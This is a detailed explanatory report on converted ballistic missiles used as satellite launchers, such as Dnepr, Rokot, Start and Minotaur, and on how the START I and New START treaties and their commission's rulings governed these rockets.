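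Around the time of the handbook, Elon Musk tried to buy Dnepr rockets from Russia. He could not find any at a price he liked, and later founded SpaceX. By 2017 its Falcon 9 cost less than 2,900 dollars per kilogram in GAO's table, under a third of Dnepr's price.

### Why Dnepr stopped flying

The programme ended because the conversion needed both Russia and Ukraine, which were in conflict after 2014. In February 2015, after reports that Russia would soon end the joint project, the head of Kosmotras promised three launches that year, according to Seradata's *Kosmotras tries to reassure customers* (2015). Only one took place, on 25 March, carrying a South Korean satellite.

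Sergei Karakaev, the commander of Russia's missile forces, later said that the president had suspended the conversion programme on 15 April (*Moscow Confirms Suspension of Russian-Ukrainian 'Dnepr' Rocket Launches*). Russia's space agency also announced a suspension and left the programme's future open (The Moscow Times, *Moscow Suspends Russian-Ukrainian Nuclear Missile Conversion Program*). The agency later withdrew permission to launch from Baikonur altogether.

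Kosmotras hoped to continue as an all-Russian company with a successor to the Dnepr called Baikal. In a comment in Seradata's *Dnepr end game*, Phil Hylands thought this very optimistic because Ukraine would still have had a part in re-engineering the missiles. By the end of 2016 the remaining customers had moved to other rockets. The owner of a Spanish radar satellite cancelled its contract after an 18-month delay, and an American–German pair of satellites that measure the Earth's gravity moved to a Falcon 9.

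Kosmotras stopped launching after March 2015 because it lost political permission and access to the Ukrainian engineers who knew the design. The arms treaties played no part. Kosmotras stated in its handbook that the programme complied fully with them, and the remaining missiles were still as launchable in April as they had been in March.

### Rokot and Strela

The SS-19 has two main stages, weighs about half as much as the SS-18, and carried six warheads as a weapon. The Khrunichev factory in Moscow, which had built the missile, kept both stages for Rokot and replaced everything above them with a new upper stage, Briz-KM. The two missile stages burn for about five minutes in total, while Briz-KM can burn for fifty. Briz-KM can also restart its engine, so it can coast to a higher orbit and fire again there. This made Rokot a more capable space launcher than a bare SS-19, and Rokot resembled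 the SS-19 less than Dnepr resembled the SS-18.

Rokot first flew in November 1990 and first reached orbit in December 1994, both times from Baikonur. In 1995 Khrunichev and a German partner founded Eurockot in Bremen to sell launches to foreign customers. The company moved its operations to a pad at Plesetsk in northern Russia that had served the smaller Kosmos rockets since 1967. It made its first commercial launch there in May 2000.

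The best-known failure came in October 2005, when a missing command left the second stage running and Europe lost its ice-measuring satellite CryoSat. Its replacement, CryoSat-2, launched on a Dnepr in 2010.

Rokot kept flying for almost five years after Dnepr stopped, because the Russian government also used it for its own satellites. But it also depended on a Ukrainian control system, and Russia set out to replace the supplier. Rokot last launched on 26 December 2019, carrying three Russian communications satellites. Russia has planned a version called Rokot-M, with Russian electronics, for the same pad, but it has not flown. Sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine stopped Eurockot's business, so Rokot-M's customers would have to be mainly Russian.

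Strela, from the bureau that designed the SS-19, was much closer to the original missile. Its engineers kept the section that had steered the warheads and used it to place the satellite in orbit, as Yuzhnoye had done with the SS-18. Strela flew from a silo at Baikonur in December 2003, June 2013 and December 2014, and two of the three flights carried the bureau's own radar satellites. It cost little to develop but had almost no commercial market.

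### Start, Shtil and Volna

The SS-25 was a solid-fuelled missile launched from a truck. Its Moscow designers added a fourth stage to make Start-1, and a further stage to make the longer Start. The truck and solid propellant needed little preparation at the launch site, and Start-1 could fly from level ground. It flew first from Plesetsk in March 1993 and later from Svobodny in Russia's far east, where it launched American, Swedish and Israeli satellites. The longer Start flew once, in March 1995, and failed. The last of the two rockets' seven launches was in April 2006. Because the SS-25 was mobile, the two countries had to settle separately how START I applied to these rockets.

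The submarine missiles were used less as space launchers. In July 1998 the Russian submarine *Novomoskovsk*, submerged in the Barents Sea, launched a Shtil carrying two small German satellites, the first commercial payload put into orbit from a submarine. A second Shtil followed in May 2006. Volna mostly carried scientific equipment on short suborbital flights. Its one attempt to reach orbit, in June 2005, failed when the first stage shut down after 83 seconds. The rocket was carrying a solar sail that an American space society had paid for.

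These launches were attractive to the navy, whose crews needed practice firing missiles anyway, but less so to satellite owners. The payload had to fit under the nose of a missile designed for a submarine tube, which left room for only a small satellite.

### Minotaur: American motors with new upper stages

The American conversions kept less of the missile. The Air Force stores the solid-fuelled motors in bunkers at Hill Air Force Base in Utah and Camp Navajo in Arizona. For each launch, a programme office picks a suitable set of motors, refurbishes them at Hill and sends them to the launch site, where a company stacks new upper stages, a new control section and a nose cover on top. Orbital ATK, now part of Northrop Grumman, was the only American company flying such rockets to orbit in 2017.

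Minotaur I uses two Minuteman II motors and two or three new ones, and lifts up to about 500 kilograms. Minotaur IV uses three Peacekeeper motors and one or two new ones, for payloads of roughly 500 to 2,000 kilograms. GAO counted eleven space launches of Minotaur I starting in 2000 and three of Minotaur IV starting in 2010. A further version, Minotaur V, carried a NASA mission to the Moon in 2013. Thirteen of these fifteen launches took place by 2011, and the pace fell sharply after that.

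Launches have continued at long intervals since then. A Minotaur IV flew from Cape Canaveral in August 2017, and others carried satellites for the National Reconnaissance Office, which operates American spy satellites, in July 2020 and April 2025. A Minotaur I also carried satellites for the office in June 2021. This number of flights did not require many launch sites. According to *Historic Background*, the United States declared only two of its five permitted space launch facilities during START I, Wallops Island in Virginia and Vandenberg in California.

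Ageing is harder to check in a solid motor than in a liquid-fuelled missile, which crews can drain and inspect. The Air Force watches for cracks in the propellant, discolouration and odd smells, and it fires some stored motors on the ground to see how the rest are likely to behave. For a Peacekeeper launch, the testing costs about 4.5 million dollars, more than refurbishment and transport combined.

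### Why American companies cannot buy the motors

The 1998 law allows surplus missiles to carry government payloads under the conditions described earlier and bars them from commercial launches. Before each use, the NASA Administrator or the Secretary of the Air Force must find that an exception applies, and the agency must certify this to several committees of Congress. For the 2013 Moon mission, NASA relied on the exception for cases where no cost-effective American commercial rocket met the requirements.

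In 2016 Congress asked GAO what would happen if the Air Force could sell the motors to launch companies. The answer depended mostly on the price. GAO worked out a break-even price, at which the Air Force would recover its costs of testing, refurbishing and moving the motors, minus the storage and disposal costs that it would save. For a set of three Peacekeeper motors, in millions of dollars, that is

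$$4.454 + 0.838 + 1.291 + 1.956 - 0.183 \approx 8.36$$

where the fourth figure covers programme staff and other mission costs. The same sum for two Minuteman II motors comes to 3.96 million. Companies had very different ideas about what the motors were worth. One proposed 1.3 million dollars for a Peacekeeper set, on the grounds that the motors were a burden to the government. Another thought that the first-stage motor alone should cost 11.2 million, the price of its closest commercial equivalent.

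GAO then estimated what a customer would pay. In past launchers the motors had made up about 20 percent of the total cost, so GAO divided the cost of all the motors, old and new, by 0.2. A Peacekeeper rocket came to $47.8 million, or about $27,000 per kilogram, and a Minuteman II rocket to $35.3 million, or about $71,000 per kilogram. Start-up companies were then promising prices of $10,000 to $55,000 per kilogram, and several expected to charge $20,000 to $30,000. The Peacekeeper rocket's price would therefore have been in the middle of their range, while hardly anyone would have wanted the Minuteman II rocket.

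The old missile accounts for only a small part of the price. If the Air Force had given the Peacekeeper motors away and every other cost had stayed the same, the launch would still have cost about 39 million dollars, or about 22,000 dollars per kilogram, more than twice the price of a Dnepr. The 20 percent rule is rough, though, and a company with spare staff and an existing design might spend less.

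The launch industry mostly opposed a change. Of 16 organisations that answered an Air Force request for views, 12 opposed sales, three favoured them and one was neutral. Opponents argued that cheap government motors would make it harder for new companies to raise money, because investors would see that the government might enter the market at any time. Investors had put about 13.3 billion dollars into new space companies between 2000 and 2015, a fifth of it in 2015. NASA officials added that the start-ups were working on new liquid-fuelled engines, and that surplus Cold War motors could stifle this work.

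Another objection was that a sale open to everyone would in practice have helped one firm. Only one company that GAO interviewed both wanted the motors and could fit them to a rocket it already had. A competitor estimated that adapting an existing rocket would cost $50 to $60 million, and a new design nearly $400 million. Commerce Department officials also warned that selling below cost could count as a subsidy under international trade rules.

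Supporters pointed out that foreign rockets had launched about 100 American-made satellites since 2006. They expected an American rocket of this size to give customers more choice, and more control over the launch date than a shared ride on a larger rocket. But about 90 percent of those satellites weighed 150 kilograms or less, and most had probably shared a rocket, so it isn't clear how many Minotaurs they would have filled.

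The industry's case seems stronger, though many of the organisations making it were protecting their own business, and GAO warned that its interviews did not represent the whole industry. The possible gain to the government was small. Storing and maintaining the stock of about 720 motors, and disposing of old ones, cost $17 million a year, but the Air Force stores motors in groups and saves much money only when a whole bunker is empty. Emptying a bunker of six first stages would take six launches. GAO made no recommendation, partly because the Air Force had not finished its own study.

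Arms control affected the dispute mainly over who would hold the motors. The Air Force assumed that it would keep control of them until they reached the launch site, to avoid breaching treaties and rules against the spread of missiles. When GAO's report came out, SpaceNews described it as rekindling an old argument and offering material to both sides.

### What each launch did to the stock

Every launch used up one missile. The first and second stages of a Dnepr crashed into drop zones, and the third stayed in space until it fell and burned up. The other treaty party could follow each launch from the ground, because START I required at least 24 hours' notice and, as *Historic Background* records, delivery of the telemetry tapes within 65 days.

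The Russian launches in the table used 69 missiles. The 22 SS-18s could have carried 220 warheads, and the 37 SS-19s another 222. That is a noticeable amount compared with START I's ceiling of 6,000 deployed warheads, although most of these missiles had already left service or were about to.

A missile set aside for space launch is gone only once it flies. Until then, it sits in a canister in much the same condition as before, and it sits there longer if launches are infrequent. Kosmotras flew 22 missiles and described about 150 as available, so for most of the SS-18s the prospect of a launch was a reason to keep them, at least for a while. A party that wanted to get rid of its missiles would have scrapped them.

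The United States also destroyed many more surplus motors than it used for space launches. By mid-2017, fifteen Minotaur space launches had used about 34 motors. Over the six years from 2011, the Air Force destroyed 369 Minuteman II motors that had become unusable, by burning or exploding them or by having contractors remove the propellant. It destroyed no Peacekeeper motors, because these were newer and in good condition. GAO expected the Minuteman II stock to run out in nine or ten years, almost entirely through disposal, and expected commercial sales to barely change this. It estimated that the Peacekeeper stock would last 13 to 22 years with government launches alone, and 11 to 13 if commercial launches were added.

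A launch also gave the owner information about its remaining missiles. Kosmotras treated successful flights of SS-18s after different periods in storage as evidence that the maintenance worked, and it counted the first two Dnepr launches in the missile's reliability record. Russia still had SS-18s on duty, so a customer who paid for a satellite launch was also paying for a test of an old Russian missile with the same first two stages, fired from the same type of silo. The test didn't provide the accuracy data that a flight with reentry vehicles would have. The United States gained less from Minotaur launches because it had retired both missile types.

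## How were the cases settled that the treaty text had not foreseen?

START I's provisions on space launches suited a complete missile of a known type that its owner launched from a declared site in its own country. They did not fit some cases. The Start launcher left its factory in two pieces, Russia planned to fly Dnepr from a working missile base, and the parties expected some launches to take place in other countries.

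Cases that the START I text had not foreseen went to the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission (JCIC), where delegations from the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine met about twice a year, usually in Geneva. The delegations could sign a numbered agreement, often to change a detailed procedure. They could also initial a joint statement, usually to settle how they read a provision, and the initials committed their governments to the text. On some matters each delegation instead read out a matching "coordinated" statement of what its government understood or intended. A delegation that had failed to persuade the others could still put its own view on record. Most of the texts are in two US State Department collections. *START Treaty JCIC Joint Statements* runs to July 2001, and *START Treaty Supplemental Documents* (2002) has the American versions of the other statements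 up to March 2002.

According to the American commentary at FAS, the parties could change the protocols without a formal amendment, but no clause allowed this for the articles. The commission's delegations could depart from an article only where it included the words "unless otherwise agreed" or the treaty gave them a specific power, as it did for launches from ships and aircraft.

### Which rockets counted as missiles

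The main ruling on space launchers is Joint Statement 21, which the five delegations initialled on 28 September 1995. Under it, a space-launch vehicle that contained the first stage of a missile type listed in Annex F, the technical section of the treaty's database, was legally a missile of that type. A Rokot was therefore an SS-19, despite its new upper stage, and all the SS-19 rules on sites, notices and telemetry applied to it.

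A rocket that used only the upper stages of a missile fell outside the treaty, no matter how many of those stages it had or how much it could lift. So the United States could have built a small launcher from the second and third stages of a Peacekeeper and kept it anywhere, without declaring it under START I. This rule seems reasonable because the first stage is the largest part of a missile and the easiest to find, and without it the remaining stages can't carry the missile's normal load to its normal range.

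Annex F listed types in service and retired types but not former types, so Joint Statement 21 did not bring rockets made from Polaris or Titan II stages back under the treaty.

The parties also had to decide how to treat missiles modified to make space launchers. An extra stage or a different launch weight could have made the rocket count as a "new type" of ICBM, or as a "variant" of the old one if the difference was smaller. Its owner would then have had to exhibit the rocket to the other side and enter its technical data in Annex F. In Joint Statement 21 the parties agreed that a space launcher would be neither a new type nor a variant, even if it differed from the original missile in its number of stages, dimensions, propellant, launch weight or throw-weight (the weight that a missile can deliver to a given range). They also dropped the exhibition and Annex F requirements for these launchers.

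All this held only as long as nobody flight-tested the rocket with a reentry vehicle. The condition was well chosen because the other side could hope to observe such a test. It also meant that an owner could not use satellite launches to prove that a modified missile worked and then arm it without facing the rules for new missiles.

The table shows how these decisions sorted the rockets.

| Rocket | Missile parts in it | Status under START I | Where the parties settled it |
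|---|---|---|---|
| Dnepr | SS-18, all stages | An SS-18 | Joint Statement 21 |
| Rokot | SS-19, first two stages | An SS-19 | Joint Statement 21 |
| Minotaur I | Minuteman II, first two stages | A Minuteman II | Joint Statement 21 |
| Start | SS-25, all three stages | An SS-25, with special conditions | Joint Statement 21 |
| Any rocket with upper stages only | Second or later stages | Outside the treaty | Joint Statement 21 |
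| STARS | Polaris A-3, first two stages | Outside the treaty | Twenty-ninth Agreed Statement |
| Pegasus | None | Outside the treaty | American statement of January 1991, which the Soviet side accepted |

### Why Start needed its own ruling

START I counted an SS-25 by its canister, but the longer, five-stage version of Start came in two canister sections. One held the SS-25's first and second stages and a new stage, and the other held the SS-25's third stage and another new stage.

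The first stage of an SS-25 was therefore in a different container from the third stage. Under the Twenty-eighth Agreed Statement, that one separated stage could have brought every SS-25 under the first-stage rule, and Russia had hundreds on duty.

The Twenty-eighth Agreed Statement contained the words "unless otherwise agreed", so the commission could act. The parties agreed that Start would not affect the status of other SS-25s, provided that Russia kept the two sections together, in exactly this arrangement, until crews prepared the rocket for launch at a space launch facility or test range. They also agreed that joining the sections there would not count as "assembly". They probably specified this because START I gave inspectors the right to look for covert assembly of mobile missiles, and joining two parts of an SS-25 at a remote site could have looked like covert assembly.

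The United States could check at least the first part of this journey. Its monitors worked permanently at the gates of the Votkinsk plant, which the Start launcher left in two sections. They had first come to make sure that the plant was no longer making the SS-20, a missile that the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles had banned.

The ruling applies to rockets that left Votkinsk after 1 March 1995, but the parties initialled it almost seven months later. They appear to have backdated it to cover the five-stage Start, whose only flight, in March, had failed. This was lenient but did no obvious harm, since the alternative was to change the counting rule for a whole class of missiles because of one launch.

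The parties refused to make the Start ruling a general rule. They would decide "on a case-by-case basis" about any other space launcher whose first stage travelled apart from the rest of its missile. By July 2001, the joint statements recorded such a decision only for Start.

### Why Pegasus was different

The air-launched Pegasus raised a bigger problem than the Start launcher. START I banned ballistic missiles launched from aircraft, so the United States would have needed a special agreement to fly Pegasus if the Soviet side had classed it as one. The United States therefore settled the matter before signature, on the grounds that every stage of Pegasus was new.

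The argument rests on the rocket's history because its physical abilities would not have settled the matter. Pegasus and Minotaur I both put small satellites into orbit, and either could in principle have carried a small warhead a long way. But nobody had tested or deployed the stages of Pegasus as part of a weapon. A rocket with a Pegasus motor on top of a Minuteman II first stage would have counted as a Minuteman II under Joint Statement 21.

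If rockets are classified by their history, a country could design a "space rocket" that it intends to use as a missile. START I guarded against this partly through its testing rule, under which a rocket flown as a weapon would have become a weapon-delivery vehicle. The Second Agreed Statement also confirmed that either side could ask the commission to consider whether a new system was a new kind of strategic arm. Both safeguards depend on the other side noticing the test or the new system.

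### Telling one stage from another

Counting by first stage works only if inspectors can tell the stages apart. The Minuteman II, which supplied motors for satellite launchers, had the same first stage as the Minuteman III, which was deployed as a weapon. The United States put a permanent decal with the Roman numeral II or III on each motor case, and in December 1995 the parties accepted that inspectors could use these decals for counting.

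A decal is weak evidence because the owner applies it. The parties could accept it because START I did not cap undeployed Minuteman missiles of either type, so little depended on the label. They still argued over the older Minuteman I. Its first stage has the same dimensions, and the United States still had 26 of them in May 1996. According to the US State Department, Russia agreed that the Minuteman I was a former type but kept asserting that it was a Minuteman III. The American delegation called this illogical but said it made no practical difference.

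The parties marked training dummies much more strongly, with damage that inspectors could see. Under Joint Statement 8, of April 1993, a dummy SS-18 had to have a hole through its canister and another through the first-stage propellant section. A dummy Peacekeeper needed a hole at least 25 millimetres wide through the motor casing, and a dummy Minuteman needed a notch in one of its nozzles. This method could not be used for satellite launchers, which need a working first stage, so the parties regulated them by where they were and what they carried.

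### A disagreement over the upper stages

The first-stage rule also caused a dispute about how to eliminate missiles, which the commission had not resolved by the end of 2000. START I set procedures for eliminating mobile ICBMs, and it classed the Peacekeeper as mobile. In December 2000 the United States stated that these procedures applied only to the Peacekeeper's first stage, because the treaty treated the first stage as the missile. Russia replied the same day that a mobile ICBM had to be eliminated "completely and with verification".

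The dispute affected space launchers. On the American view, the Air Force could destroy a first stage and keep the second and third for other rockets, which START I would then not cover, while on the Russian view it would have had to destroy all three. Russia could also argue that the result was unequal, because that same month the parties approved a procedure for Ukraine's SS-24s, a mobile type counted as a whole missile, that required Ukraine to destroy, among other parts, the motor cases of all three stages, the nozzles, the platform for the reentry vehicles and the canister.

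The American reading follows from the text, and Joint Statement 21 supports it, at least for rockets made of upper stages. But the rule favoured the United States only because it stored its missiles in pieces. The commission recorded both positions and took the matter no further.

### What each side had to tell the other

In 1995 the parties had agreed to give each other technical data, development plans and photographs of their space launchers in advance, without settling which data or how far in advance. They did so in Joint Statement 31, on 3 March 1999. The owner had to provide at least:

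- the rocket's name, and the missile type that supplied its first stage
- the total number of stages, and which of the upper ones came from missiles
- the length of the rocket, or of its canister or canister sections
- the type of launcher and the method of launch
- the calculated weight of the fuelled rocket without its payload

The owner could leave out any item that matched the figures already in Annex F. Dnepr's lower stages were unaltered, so there may have been little to report for it. None of the items concerns the satellite, which fits START I's general treatment of payloads.

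The deadline was the latest of three dates: ten days before the rocket first left a missile factory, ten days before its first assembly elsewhere, or 30 days after Joint Statement 31 took effect. For a converted missile assembled at the launch site, the other side might therefore learn the design only ten days before assembly. That left little time to study the rocket, but the other side also received separate notices of movements and launches, and the design information was due only once for each design. The 30-day period ended around the start of April 1999, the month of Dnepr's first flight.

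### Launches from foreign soil

START I forbade the parties to base strategic arms outside their national territory, and a satellite launcher with an ICBM first stage was a strategic arm. In Joint Statement 21 the parties agreed that they could move such rockets to space launch facilities abroad, and that rockets there would not count as "based". The launching country had to keep ownership and control of the rocket, its launcher and the support equipment. Without this condition, a party could have used a commercial launch to transfer a missile to another country, which the treaty also forbade.

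The parties spent the next five years working out the details. Joint Statement 32, of 28 July 1999, covers the equipment used for launches from foreign sites. Before a site closed, the launching country had to bring home its launchers, support equipment and canisters. It could refurbish and reuse the returned canisters. If it destroyed a canister at the site instead, its own personnel had to do the work in the open, without explosives, and leave the remains visible to satellites until they were shipped home. The other parties would receive at least five days' notice before any of this equipment left the site. In a coordinated statement the same day, the parties promised the same notice before returning an unused rocket.

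In March 2000 the delegations addressed how a party would open a space launch facility abroad. According to the US Department of Defense's *Unclassified Annex to the Statement by the United States Representative* (2000), the United States intended to consult the other parties at least 120 days before declaring a new one. It would tell them the site's name and location, the planned declaration date, how long it expected to use the site and which rockets would go there. It would keep its equipment within five kilometres of up to four declared reference points, or else give the coordinates. It would also agree with the host government that it would keep ownership and control, and its own personnel would operate the rockets. Because the statement was coordinated, the other four parties made matching commitments.

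The other parties could not veto a site. The text states that START I did not require advance agreement and that consultations would not impede legitimate commercial launches. Still, 120 days was enough time for a worried government to raise the matter with the host country, whose consent the launching country needed anyway. The commitment was weaker than a joint statement because the parties described their intentions without formally binding themselves.

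These provisions probably mattered more to Russia, which sold launches, than to the United States, which mostly did not let its own missiles carry commercial payloads. The parties said they were concerned about the spread of ballistic missile technology as well as verification. A host country would have had a working ICBM first stage on its soil for weeks, and control by the owner's personnel was the main safeguard against the host's engineers learning from it.

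### Baikonur

Rokot, Strela and Dnepr all flew from Baikonur in Kazakhstan, the best-known launch site outside Russia. None of the joint statements on space launchers mentions Baikonur, but such a statement may not have been necessary. In the Lisbon Protocol of 1992, through which Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine took on START I, the parties agreed to treat the combined territory of those four states as the Soviet Union's national territory. On that reading, Baikonur was not a foreign site, and the provisions on launches abroad were meant for countries outside the treaty.

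Kazakhstan was also a full member of the commission, and its delegate initialled Joint Statements 21, 31 and 32. Joint Statement 19, from February 1995, allowed the four successor states to send notices to the United States on one another's behalf, which suited a Russian rocket launched from Kazakhstan.

Baikonur's silos used up part of the shared allowance of ten silos and mobile launchers at launch sites. The parties apparently changed that number. The US Department of Defense's list of the commission's agreements includes such a change as No. 45, after No. 44, which the parties signed in December 2000. The list gives only titles, not the new number or the site that prompted the change.

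### Nenoksa and the American sites

Nenoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, is a test range for submarine missiles. Russia removed a piece of land from the range and declared it a space launch facility. Article IV(11)(c) did not prevent this, because the 100-kilometre distance applied to missile bases and deployment areas, not to test ranges.

American inspectors could visit the test range but not a space launch facility, so Russia had removed land from inspection by redrawing a boundary. Joint Statement 17 of October 1994, the general rule on changing a site's use, made this worse. It did not count a change of function as an elimination, so the other side did not get to make a closing inspection.

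On 8 March 2000 the United States accepted the revised map of the range. In return, Russia agreed to let American inspectors enter the new launch site once, during their next routine inspection of the range. The map was dated 5 December 1994, the day START I entered into force, so the question had been open for more than five years. The delegations also made a coordinated statement that Joint Statement 17 applied only when a whole facility changed use. To convert part of a facility, a party had to exclude that part from the old site's map and declare it as a new facility or as part of another.

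The single visit showed only what was on the land when it stopped being part of the range. Afterwards the Americans had to rely on satellites and notices, as they did at other launch sites. The boundary still had legal force, because Russia could test a missile with reentry vehicles from the range but would have broken the treaty by launching one with them from the land next door. The two sites shared a stretch of coast, so a foreign observer would have needed to know exactly where a rocket took off to tell whether the launch was allowed.

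The United States did the opposite at Vandenberg in California, which was both a test range and a declared launch site. By December 1995 it had concluded that inspectors could examine the open pad at the range, and it provided a new map with the pad inside the inspectable area. At Cape Canaveral it declared nothing, because the exemption for the six disused pads there let it wait until it needed a pad.

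### Dombarovsky

The silo field at Dombarovsky was harder to reconcile with the treaty than any of these places, because it was an operational missile base. Russia listed 52 active SS-18 silos there in July 2004. The newspaper Kommersant later put the number of missiles at 46, which suggests that one group of silos was already empty. In March 2005, a discussion on the website Russian strategic nuclear forces raised both siting problems, the ban on overlap and the 100-kilometre distance. The base, under the name Yasny, hosted its first Dnepr launch in July 2006 and two more before START I expired in December 2009.

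The public documents do not show how the parties resolved the conflict. The published joint statements end in 2001 and the published plenary statements in 2002, years before the launches. None of the titles in the Defense Department's list of agreements, which runs to No. 55, mentions Dombarovsky. A settlement could be recorded in a later joint statement, in the data that the parties exchanged every six months, in confidential correspondence, or in the separate numbered series that the commission kept for changes to site boundaries.

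Two solutions look unlikely under the treaty text. Russia could have cut one group of silos out of the base's map, as it did at Nenoksa. The best candidates were the groups at the northern and southern ends of the field. This would have solved the overlap but not the distance problem, because even a silo at the edge of the field was far less than 100 kilometres from the next one. Russia could also have closed the base and kept a launch site on part of it, as the Twenty-sixth Agreed Statement allowed, but it would have had to give up the other silos, and it had dozens of missiles on duty at the base.

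A formal exemption would also have been difficult. In Article IV(4)(a), the words "unless otherwise agreed" apply to the limit of five launch sites, but neither the ban on overlap nor the 100-kilometre rule has a similar clause. The negotiators had made exceptions to other distance rules, such as those for two missile storage sites at Khrizolitovyy and Surovatikha, but they wrote these into the treaty before signing it. Adding a new one would apparently have required an amendment.

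That leaves two more plausible explanations. As the website suggested, Russia may have kept the silo in the count and never declared a launch site at Dombarovsky. The website's writer did not think this would trouble Russia much.

Alternatively, the United States may have decided not to object, as it had in earlier cases. Russia kept mobile launchers with dummy missiles at the Plesetsk test range, where the United States believed the treaty forbade them. In July 1999 the American delegation announced that it would not object to up to 20 of them, "as a matter of policy and without prejudice to its legal position", but it withdrew this statement a year later. In August 2000 the United States accepted temporary housing for 18 SS-25 launchers at two bases where Russia had run short of money to build shelters, and stated that this did not set a precedent. The website's writer expected similar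 leeway for Dombarovsky.

The undeclared silo seems the more likely of the two, because Russia needed nobody's consent for it and lost little by it. It also fits the purpose of the rules, since the ban on overlap and the 100-kilometre distance kept uncounted silos away from the armed force so that a party could not hide extra weapons among its launch sites. If the Dombarovsky silos stayed in the count, Russia could not use them to hide extra weapons, and each launch left it with one SS-18 fewer.

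The published statements contain no accusation that either side had misused a space launch, for example by flying a reentry vehicle from a launch site. The parties did raise smaller matters. Russian inspectors noticed that the treaty's list of displays omitted a mock-up of a Poseidon missile in a Washington museum, and they questioned the covers that the United States put over the reentry vehicles of Minuteman IIIs during inspections. So a serious suspicion about a launch before 2002 would probably have come up in the commission, but it might not have become public, because the published statements are the unclassified American versions.

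## What did New START change, and what applies today?

START I expired on 5 December 2009. Its limits on space launch sites ended with it, as did the commission's rulings on rockets such as Rokot and Start. New START entered into force fourteen months later, but from its signing on 8 April 2010 the parties provisionally applied parts of it, including the definitions and the duty to give notice of launches.

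New START has much less on satellites than START I had. The treaty text, the 2010 *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*, mentions space launch facilities only in Article IV(3), as places where a party may keep undeployed missiles and launchers. The details are in its ten-part Protocol, published by the US Department of Defense. Part Nine consists of ten agreed statements, none of which concerns space launches. The fullest guide to what the parties meant is the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the US government's commentary for the Senate.

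### What carried over from START I

New START kept START I's definition of a space launch facility almost word for word. A party could again choose whether to declare such a site, but it could not keep missiles anywhere it had not declared as some kind of facility. New START also shortened the list of recognised facilities. It kept space launch facilities but dropped rail garrisons, parking sites and static display sites, which are on START I's list in the U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex*.

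The negotiators also kept START I's classification of missiles by type and, in Article III(4), its rules for counting first stages and canisters. The first-stage rule still covered every American missile type. Like START I, New START had no procedure for converting a ballistic missile into something else.

Article III(8) lists the missile types that existed in 2010. It includes, under their Russian names, all the missiles used to make the Russian launchers described earlier: the SS-18 (RS-20), SS-19 (RS-18), SS-25 (RS-12M), SS-N-18 (RSM-50) and SS-N-23 (RSM-54). It also includes the Minuteman II and the Peacekeeper, the two American missiles that supplied motors for Minotaur. The United States no longer deployed either missile, but they were listed because it had not yet eliminated all of their silos.

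Under Article III(6), New START no longer applied to a missile type once its owner had eliminated or converted all of that type's launchers. This was simpler than START I's categories of retired and former missiles, and more favorable to the United States. START I would have kept the Peacekeeper under the cap on spare mobile missiles even after retirement. Under New START, the United States could release all its Peacekeeper motors from the treaty by eliminating or converting the remaining old silos. Russia couldn't do the same for the SS-18 or SS-19 while it kept them on duty.

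New START did not restate Joint Statement 21, the 1995 ruling that a space launcher with a missile's first stage was legally that missile and never a new type. New START treated a missile as a new type if, for example, it had a different number of stages, or if its first stage differed by more than 3 percent in length or diameter. A Rokot, with its extra upper stage, might therefore have counted as a new type. But the American commentary mentions "launch systems containing the first stage" of a treaty missile alongside the missiles themselves, which suggests that the U.S. government still thought in terms of the 1995 ruling.

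### How launchers at space launch sites counted

START I left launchers at space launch sites out of its main ceilings and gave them a separate cap of 20. New START had no separate cap. It treated a silo or mobile launcher at a space launch facility as "non-deployed", even with a rocket inside, and counted it toward the limit of 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. An open pad, or soft-site launcher, fell into neither category and did not count toward the limit.

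The table shows what this meant for individual rockets. A missile carrying a satellite had no reentry vehicles, so it added no warheads.

| Rocket and place | Toward 700 deployed missiles and bombers | Toward 1,550 warheads | Toward 800 launchers and bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SS-18 with ten reentry vehicles, in a silo at its base | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| Dnepr in an ordinary silo at the same base | 1 | 0 | 1 |
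| Dnepr in a silo at a declared space launch facility | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Rokot or Minotaur on an open pad | 0 | 0 | 0 |

American space launch facilities had only open pads, so the United States counted no launchers there. The new rule therefore burdened Russia, which launched Dnepr from silos. Each silo that Russia kept for launching satellites counted toward its limit of 800, even when empty.

New START controlled the same risk as START I in a different way. Under START I, a party could have up to ten silos or mobile launchers at its launch sites without giving up anything else, but no more than ten. New START set no separate cap on them, but once a party reached the overall limit of 800, it had to give up something else for each one it added. According to the commentary, the limit of 800 was meant to restrict a party's ability to "break out" by loading spare launchers.

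On paper the new rule allowed a much larger breakout. A party with 700 deployed missiles and bombers had room for 100 more launchers. If all of these had been SS-18 silos at space launch facilities, and the party had secretly put ten reentry vehicles on each missile, the addition would have been

$$\frac{100 \times 10}{1550} \approx 65\%$$

of the warhead limit. The equivalent figure for START I was about 3 percent. But nobody had a reason to build a hundred satellite silos, and the same 100 places also had to cover test silos, empty silos and empty submarine tubes. A more realistic case is ten silos, START I's old maximum. Fully armed, they would have added 100 warheads, or 6.5 percent of 1,550, compared with 1.7 percent of START I's 6,000. The lower ceiling made the same ten silos almost four times as important.

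New START set no overall limit on missiles in storage. It dropped START I's cap of 250 on spare mobile missiles and did not cap the others. As under START I, the protection against stored missiles came from the shortage of launchers.

### The rules side by side

| Matter | START I | New START |
|---|---|---|
| Number of space launch facilities | Five, unless the parties agreed otherwise | No cap |
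| Launchers at these facilities | 20, of which ten could be silos or mobile launchers | No separate cap; silos and mobile launchers count toward the 800 |
| Missiles at these facilities | No more than the launchers there, with exceptions for some retired types | No cap |
| Distance from missile bases | 100 kilometres, and no overlap | No rule |
| What counts as a missile | The first stage, or the missile in its canister | The same |
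| Missiles with reentry vehicles flown from these facilities | Banned | No specific ban |
| Telemetry | Every flight, with up to eleven exceptions a year | At most five flights a year, which the launching party chooses |
| Signals from the payload | Open until the payload reaches orbit | Exempt from the start |
| Advance notice of launches | Required | Required |
| Inspection of space launch facilities | None | None |

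New START's articles also omit START I's bans on ballistic missiles launched from aircraft and on systems for putting weapons of mass destruction into full or partial orbit. The Outer Space Treaty covers such weapons in orbit, but lawyers have generally not read it as covering a weapon that comes down before completing an orbit.

### Telemetry and notices

Of the rules that affected space launches, New START changed those on telemetry the most. The parties exchanged telemetry data on an equal number of launches each year, up to five each. The treaty's Bilateral Consultative Commission had to meet within the first 65 days of each year to discuss the previous year's launches. Once the parties had agreed on a number, each chose which of its own launches to share data on.

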